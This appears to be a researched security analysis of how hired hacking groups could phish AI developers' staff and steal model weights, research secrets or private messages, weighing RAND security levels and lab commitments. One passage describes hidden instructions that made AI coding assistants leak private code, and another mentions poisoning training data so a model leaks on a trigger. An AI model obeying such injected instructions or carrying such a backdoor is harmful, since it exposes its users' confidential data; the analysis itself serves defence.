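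Greig puts the price at $1,500 to join and then $500 a month, while an investigator at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase puts it at $100 to $300 a month, according to *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026). The investigators traced about $1.1 million in payments from over 700 cryptocurrency addresses, an average of no more than about $1,570 per address, which could fit either price. Even at the higher price, joining and subscribing for three months would cost $3,000, well within RAND's $10,000 limit for an OC2 operation.

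EvilTokens' customers seem to have attacked many organisations but seldom got far into any one of them. The totals were 12,000 mailboxes at 10,000 organisations, or about 1.2 each. That average would probably be higher if the attackers had often moved from one employee to the next, although they could also have reached shared files from a single account. Most seem to have wanted money, since the AI tools searched a stolen mailbox for invoices, payment discussions and the people who could authorise transfers.

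Greig reports that Microsoft thought criminals used to need days or weeks to go through a mailbox, while EvilTokens did much of the work within minutes. A hired spy who knows nothing about AI research could use a similar tool to find out which colleagues discuss a particular project, who approves access to it and whom they trust. This would make each stolen mailbox more useful for the next attack.

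Police action helps, but criminals change methods. Microsoft (2026) reported in its second-quarter review that phishing linked to the Tycoon 2FA kit fell by 92 per cent after the company led a disruption of the kit in March 2026. But Push Security saw device-code attacks on Microsoft 365 users increase 15-fold from the start of the year, and Okta found signs that some attackers had switched to them from relay sites. Roberts reports that EvilTokens' developers were already working on versions for Okta and Gmail accounts when police and Microsoft intervened. An AI developer therefore can't assume that using a different login provider makes it safe.

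### Whether hired groups could copy the callers

Attackers can easily rent the software. Biometric Update's *FBI warning on Kali365 phishing kit exposes limits of weaker authentication* reports that sellers distribute another kit to less skilled attackers through channels such as Telegram. It is harder to find someone who can phone an AI researcher, sound like a colleague from IT and keep the researcher calm while somebody else operates the fake page.

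Hired groups have some of these skills. The attackers who took over the Lebanese journalist's Apple account in 2025 checked each password and code as it came in, which is much like operating a live phishing kit. Others have posed as recruiters and arranged video calls. But a caller has to answer unexpected questions immediately, in the right accent and jargon, without the time an email writer has to think or ask an AI model for help. A firm could recruit fluent callers, but there is little public evidence that hack-for-hire firms have done so.

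They would also need to know how the target company works. Microsoft thinks the callers study employees and organisational structure beforehand, probably on social networks and professional sites. Much of that information about AI researchers is easy to find, because they put their names on papers and announce job changes publicly. Details such as how the help desk normally contacts people are harder to find, but a hired group might get them from one stolen mailbox. In a few of the 2026 cases, attackers used an employee's compromised account to send passkey messages to colleagues through the chat program Microsoft Teams.

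Being noticed is a bigger setback for a hired group than for an extortion crew, which can try another company. If the group makes twenty calls to an AI developer's staff, a single suspicious researcher who reports them could put the whole company on guard.

However, these attacks can leave few traces when they succeed. If an employee opens the link on a private phone, the company's security software may record nothing. Microsoft says the employee's memory of the call is sometimes the only evidence of how an intrusion began. Copying files slowly also suits a spy. The callers' methods would therefore work for a hired group that chose a few people carefully and stopped after the first success.

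Phone calls somewhat increase the risk of arrest, because the caller may leave a recording or a witness who remembers the voice. That matters most where local police are willing to act. British police, for example, arrested the two men suspected of running EvilTokens within weeks of Microsoft's report.

Copying the callers therefore seems well within reach of the better hired groups, and easier for them than learning to find software flaws. It would give them a way into many ordinary companies, but they could get into a hardened one only if it had left open a route that a passkey doesn't cover.

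### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how the defences combine. Suppose a hired group targets 200 employees of an AI developer that still uses passwords and codes, and each employee has a 5 per cent chance of giving away a working login. That is a reasonable guess given Cloudflare's 4 per cent, although Cloudflare's figure comes from a small sample (three people out of 76). If the employees' chances are independent, the group is almost certain to get at least one login (1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent).

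Now suppose that the developer requires passkeys and has closed most of the ways round them, and that this cuts the chance of getting a working login from each employee to 0.01 per cent. The staff are just as easy to fool, but only one deception in 500 produces a login that works. The chance of getting at least one working login from 200 employees is about 2 per cent (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰).

With a stolen login, the group may still have to get past a rule that allows only managed devices, reach a restricted system that the employee's account can't normally access, and copy the data before the security team reacts. If it has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each step, its chance of completing all three is 2.7 per cent (0.3³).

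| | Passwords and codes | Passkeys, with few ways round them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one employee gives away a working login | 5% | 0.01% |
| Chance of at least one login from 200 employees | Over 99.99% | About 2% |
| Chance of success with one try at the three barriers | About 2.7% | About 0.05% |
| Chance of success if every stolen login gives a separate try | About 24% | About 0.05% |

The last row shows the effect of retries. With a 5 per cent chance of stealing each employee's login, the group can expect to get about ten. If each login gives it an independent try at the barriers, its chance of success rises from 2.7 to about 24 per cent. Passkeys prevent most of this increase, because the group will rarely have a second login to try. Even ten independent campaigns against the company with passkeys would give it only about a 0.5 per cent chance.

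Real retries are less independent than that, because a rule against unmanaged devices that stops the first login will probably stop the other nine. Each failed attempt gives the company a chance to improve. Cloudflare, for example, tightened its treatment of newly created websites after the 2022 attack. Automatic monitoring can also cut off a stolen login quickly. Microsoft (2026) says its security software now disrupts more than 45,000 relay-site attacks a month, but nobody can turn that figure into a probability for one of the barriers without knowing how many attacks the software misses.

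Failures can also be linked in a way that helps the attacker, because a company that is careless about managed devices is likely to be careless about permissions and monitoring too. Suppose half of all companies are careless, with a 55 per cent chance of letting an attacker past each barrier, and half are careful, with a 5 per cent chance. The average for each barrier is still 30 per cent. But the average chance of getting past all three is about 8.3 per cent, three times the 2.7 per cent it would be if every company had a 30 per cent chance of failing at each barrier, because careless companies are much more likely to fail at all three.

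The 0.01 per cent figure has the same problem. It depends on employees making mistakes independently, but a forgotten setting exposes everyone at once. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer has left device-code login or a text-message fallback open to all its staff, and that 5 per cent of them would then fall for the trick. The chance that the group gets at least one login rises from 2 to about 12 per cent.

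Training would hardly change that result. If it halved the number of employees who could be fooled, a group that targeted 200 of them through the open route would still get a login more than 99 per cent of the time. Halving the chance that the route is open would reduce the 12 per cent to about 7. The three Cloudflare employees were fooled, but the attackers still couldn't get in because all of the company's applications required a key.

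## Which assets of an AI developer are within reach

The usefulness of a stolen login depends on what the thief wants to take. An AI developer's model weights, research secrets and employee messages differ in where they are stored, how many people can open them and how large they are. A hired group might be very unlikely to steal a developer's weights but still obtain a research secret from one researcher's private mailbox.

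| | Model weights | Research secrets | Staff communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Servers that train, test and run models | Code, documents, chats, meetings and people's memories | Company mail and chat, private accounts, phones and cloud backups |
| People with access | Few, if the company restricts copying | Researchers, and often engineers and IT staff | Everyone in the conversation |
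| Size | Terabytes | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Often a few gigabytes per mailbox |
| Main protection | Isolated servers, restricted software, limits on outgoing data | Sharing only with people who need to know; monitoring of files | Passkeys and managed devices at work; whatever the owner has set up at home |
| Use to a thief | A model that works at once | Better methods for many later models | Any secrets they contain, and help with the next attack |

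Model weights are the easiest of the three assets to confine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they are files in well-defined places, so a company can keep them on a limited number of servers. Employees need to run, test and modify models but seldom need to take a copy, so the company can build software that lets them do this work without copying the weights elsewhere.

A thief could also try to work out the weights by querying the model, since every answer contains a little information about them. Experts disagree widely about how practical this is. Researchers have recovered the embedding matrix of OpenAI's models through ordinary paid access, but that matrix is a small part of a model.

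A research secret is rarely kept in one place. A training recipe may exist in code, internal documents and the memories of the people who developed it, and a thief needs only one of these. The secret spreads because people, including the engineers who keep the computers running, need it for their work. Copies also pile up in poorly guarded places, such as email attachments, old chat logs, abandoned versions of the code and drafts of conference talks.

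Even the most valuable secrets can be simple enough to leak in conversation. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the attention mechanism, on which modern language models depend, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complete training system, with tens of thousands of lines of code, is much harder to remember, but a thief with access to the files can copy it easily.

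Stolen weights give the thief a working model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which made language models much more usable. Someone who had stolen this technique before publication would have had an advantage with each new model they trained.

Hired hackers have been most successful against staff communications, only some of which an AI developer controls. The developer can require passkeys for work email, but a researcher's private mailbox, phone backup and chats have only the protection the researcher has chosen.

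### Why limits on outgoing data protect only the weights

Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a mailbox 5 gigabytes, a program of 50,000 lines 2 megabytes and a short design document 100 kilobytes. The time to copy each one is its size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

| | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | About 44 hours | About 185 days |
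| Mailbox | 5 gigabytes | About 7 minutes | About 11 hours |
| Program | 2 megabytes | 0.16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Document | 100 kilobytes | 0.008 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

On the slower connection, a thief would have to go unnoticed for 185 days to remove the weights, but could take the document in under a second. To make the document take as long, the company would have to slow the connection to one bit every 20 seconds. Sending a single letter would then take nearly three minutes, which is too slow for anyone to work.

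A thief might cut the 185 days to about 46 by storing each of the model's numbers less precisely, which could shrink the file to a quarter of its size but would lower the model's quality somewhat. Using four connections at once would save as much time, unless the company limits the total data leaving its servers as well as the speed of each connection. RAND lists hardware limits on outgoing data under SL4, so a company at SL3 may not have them yet.

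The servers that answer customers are the hardest to restrict. If a model gives a billion answers a day and each averages 2 kilobytes, the answers add up to 2 terabytes, as much data as the weights. A thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, and the company now digitally signs the model text sent within its internal systems. Its stated aim is to make sure that nobody has altered the text, but such checks should also make it harder to disguise stolen weights as answers.

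A company can't protect a short document by limiting how much data leaves, so it has to check what that data contains. Software can recognise files marked as sensitive and block attempts to send them out, but it is much less likely to catch an employee who describes the idea in their own words.

### What RAND's experts thought attackers could do

In May 2025 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco and ten who contributed separately. Their study lists 44 ways of stealing a research secret. They took 38 from RAND's earlier study of weights and added six, five of which work because a person can see, hear or remember a secret:

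- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting a recording device inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of an employee in conversation
- making use of what former employees know

The sixth is to tamper with a model's training data so that the model later leaks information when it meets a particular trigger.

The experts judged several of the 44 routes feasible even for OC1, RAND's class for amateurs with up to $1,000. These routes include tricking employees (social engineering), using exposed passwords and keys, finding badly configured systems and tampering with outside software the company uses. Most rely on human or organisational mistakes and require little technical skill. Hack-for-hire firms are generally more capable than OC1, and tricking people is their main business.

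Each route is a single technique, and a real theft usually combines several, so the ratings don't mean that an amateur could steal a leading developer's training methods for $1,000. RAND combined yes-or-no judgements and converted them to a five-point scale, so the ratings don't measure how often an attempt would succeed. Only one of the 20 experts was included for expertise in AI research, although AI researchers probably know best where their colleagues keep things.

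The ratings are even more worrying for secrets than for weights because a thief after a secret has fewer steps left. A researcher's laptop may already contain the design document a thief wants, while someone after weights would have to use it to get further in. The experts were most concerned about information that people give away, including in casual conversations and conference talks. Three of the 20 experts specialised in attacks of that kind, which may have influenced the discussion, but far more worked in technical security.

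#### AI assistants that can read too much

Many programmers use an AI assistant that can search the company's code. If the assistant can read files that an employee can't open, it may reveal secret research methods when the employee asks for help. A hacker using that employee's account could ask the same questions, which could make a junior employee's login almost as useful to the hacker as a senior researcher's.

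Attackers can also target the AI coding assistants that employees use. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and passwords from private repositories. In 2026 the Hacktron researchers reached OpenAI's private code through an AI coding tool that an employee had connected to the repository. A company that limits what each employee can open needs to apply the same limits to every assistant they use.

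### Rules that would hinder a hired group

The third of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting research secrets should stop attackers in the OC3 capability category, which seems to be roughly the upper limit for hack-for-hire firms. Several of the measures at that level directly address the methods those firms use.

An AI developer can ban the use of personal devices for AI research, so that employees can't connect their own laptops or phones to research systems even through a secure remote connection. If employees follow the ban, a hired group that infects a researcher's home computer will find no research files on it and no direct way into the company's network.

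The company can also block work email on phones or require an approved app that it controls, in place of the phone's own mail program. This should keep work messages out of many of the private backups that hired hackers look for. It would be less effective against advanced spyware, which might read the approved app's screen.

Several other measures limit what an attacker can do with an employee's login or computer:

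- The company divides its secrets into compartments and keeps a list of who may enter each one.
- Administrators get extra permissions only for a particular task and a limited time.
- Software restricts screenshots, printing and copying text into unapproved programs.
- Labels on sensitive files stop them from syncing to private cloud storage.
- Monitoring software learns how each account normally behaves and flags unusual access.

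Compartments are probably the most important of these protections. They limit a researcher's login to one part of a laboratory's unpublished work, when it might otherwise give access to most of it. But AI research often combines ideas from different teams, and a secret that hundreds of engineers need can't stay in a small compartment.

RAND's third security level leaves some gaps that a patient hired group could use. Employees may still carry private phones near sensitive work, and can photograph screens even where the company has blocked screenshots. RAND advises companies to ban sending secrets by private email and unapproved chat apps from the second level onwards, but to strictly ban personal devices inside secure research areas only from the fourth. The experts generally agreed that stronger measures work but slow research down, and they disagreed about whether the protection is worth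 the delay.

A company can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that defends its weights at the fourth level and its research secrets at the second. Such a company might keep many state teams away from its weights while leaving its research secrets exposed to an ordinary industrial spy.

### Which attackers the laboratories aim to stop

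Google DeepMind's main public commitment is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could, for example, greatly help people carry out destructive cyberattacks. This level builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". These may include background checks, simulated attacks by skilled intruders and a team that can respond at any hour. A hack-for-hire firm working for a business rival would fit Google's description of external actors.

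That level of security largely does not cover state teams. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but thinks the harm stronger security would do to innovation is probably not justified in that case. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development. It recommends SL4 for a model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI at roughly the same cost, provided that the whole industry adopts SL4. These are minimums, and Google says its actual security may often be stronger.

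Anthropic's commitments have become less specific about attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic measured its main security standard by whether the company was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights. That wording covers a firm hired by a rival company, but it is less clear whether it covers one hired by a government. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but that month Anthropic extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders generally and to any insiders a state had compromised. The standard might therefore not cover a hired group that bribed a skilled employee, even if it covers the same group's phishing.

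In February 2026 Anthropic said it aimed to be highly protected against "most attackers'" attempts to steal weights, but could not guarantee any particular level of success against future attackers. "Most attackers" could include nearly all hack-for-hire groups or exclude the most capable ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its existing protections.

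Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 against the strongest states once AI can automate the work of large research teams, but it says it can't commit to this alone. It thinks AI could reach that point as soon as early 2027, while it aims to broadly improve its own security by July 2027. It has built prototypes of isolated networks and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May it had doubted that such networks were feasible within one or two years.

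Contractors as well as employees have some access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used Anthropic's platforms for human feedback between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, which is very different from being able to copy the weights. But a hired group that wanted an insider might find it easier to place one at one of those vendors than at Anthropic.

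#### Defences against spies in the office

*OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 24 November on how technology companies are responding to espionage. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and separated parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has hired people from American intelligence to watch for risks among its staff. At Meta, most employees can't enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

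These measures protect conversations and people more than weights, so the companies evidently worry about losing research secrets too. They would do little against a hired hacker who phishes a researcher's private account from another country. OpenAI told the newspaper that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", but did not specify in that statement which attackers it expects to stop.

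According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in a filing with the American financial regulator that people using false identities had sought jobs there, and that both state-backed attackers and competitors could put pressure on its staff. Competitors are the clients most likely to hire private hackers.

Google's and Anthropic's published security goals concentrate on model weights, the asset hired hackers are least likely to steal. They focus on weights partly because both companies wrote the documents to prevent catastrophic misuse of their models, not to protect trade secrets. Anthropic also withholds some details of its security to avoid helping attackers. Both companies have strong commercial reasons to guard their research methods and may do it well, but outsiders have much less basis for judging this than for judging how they protect weights.

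By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. This could also help protect research secrets, for example by flagging an account that suddenly reads documents from many projects, but it wouldn't detect someone reading a researcher's private email.

### From a private account to a research secret

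A research secret can end up in a personal account without anyone intending it. A researcher might photograph a whiteboard with a personal phone, which uploads the picture to a cloud backup. Another might send a draft home to finish at the weekend, or tell a colleague over Signal that an expensive experiment has failed. Knowing what doesn't work can save a rival a lot of time and computing power.

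The hired hackers exposed in April 2026 used fake Apple pages to reach phone backups and linked their own devices to people's Signal accounts. A group that did this to an AI researcher would not have to enter the company's network, so the company's passkeys, managed devices and monitoring would not stop it. The company might never learn that it had lost anything.

The chance of success depends on how many researchers break the rules by keeping something valuable in a private account. If 2 per cent do (an invented figure), a group that got into 50 randomly chosen researchers' accounts would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one valuable item (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). At the $384 that one service charged for a Gmail account in 2018, 50 accounts would cost $19,200, which is above RAND's limit for OC2 but far below the $1 million for OC3. AI researchers' accounts are probably harder to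 break into, so they would cost more. But the group could improve its odds by choosing people who work on the project its client cares about.

Most of what a hack-for-hire group found in private accounts would be incomplete. A message might reveal that a new kind of training data worked surprisingly well without explaining how the team made it. That could be enough for an experienced rival, who would know what to try next, but not for a hacker who has to judge what is worth selling. A small idea can leak in full through a private account, but to get a complex training system, the group would almost certainly have to reach the company's code or documents.

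#### What else stolen messages can do

A mailbox with no research secrets in it can still help someone put pressure on its owner, because messages may reveal debts, an affair, a health problem or a dispute with a manager. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a common method of extortion, in which a spy persuades someone to do a small favour that seems harmless, then says it was a serious offence and threatens to report them. Private messages would help the spy choose the person and the favour. The hackers could pass the messages to a client, who would make the threat.

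A researcher's stolen messages also help with later attacks, such as a convincing call to the help desk. An attacker could keep the messages until the researcher has moved to a more important job.

A group might get a secret by asking a researcher for it. Hired hackers already pose as recruiters to get people to click on links. With help from someone who knows AI, they could instead hold a fake job interview and ask the researcher how they solved a difficult problem. Researchers are used to discussing their work and may not realise which details their employer considers confidential. Stolen email would show who was looking for a new job and what questions would sound natural.

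A rival company can legally hire an AI developer's researchers. They can't forget what they have learned, and their former employer may struggle to prove that they used a particular secret. A rival that can recruit openly therefore has less reason to pay hackers. The best customers for stolen research may be companies and governments that few of these researchers would agree to work for.
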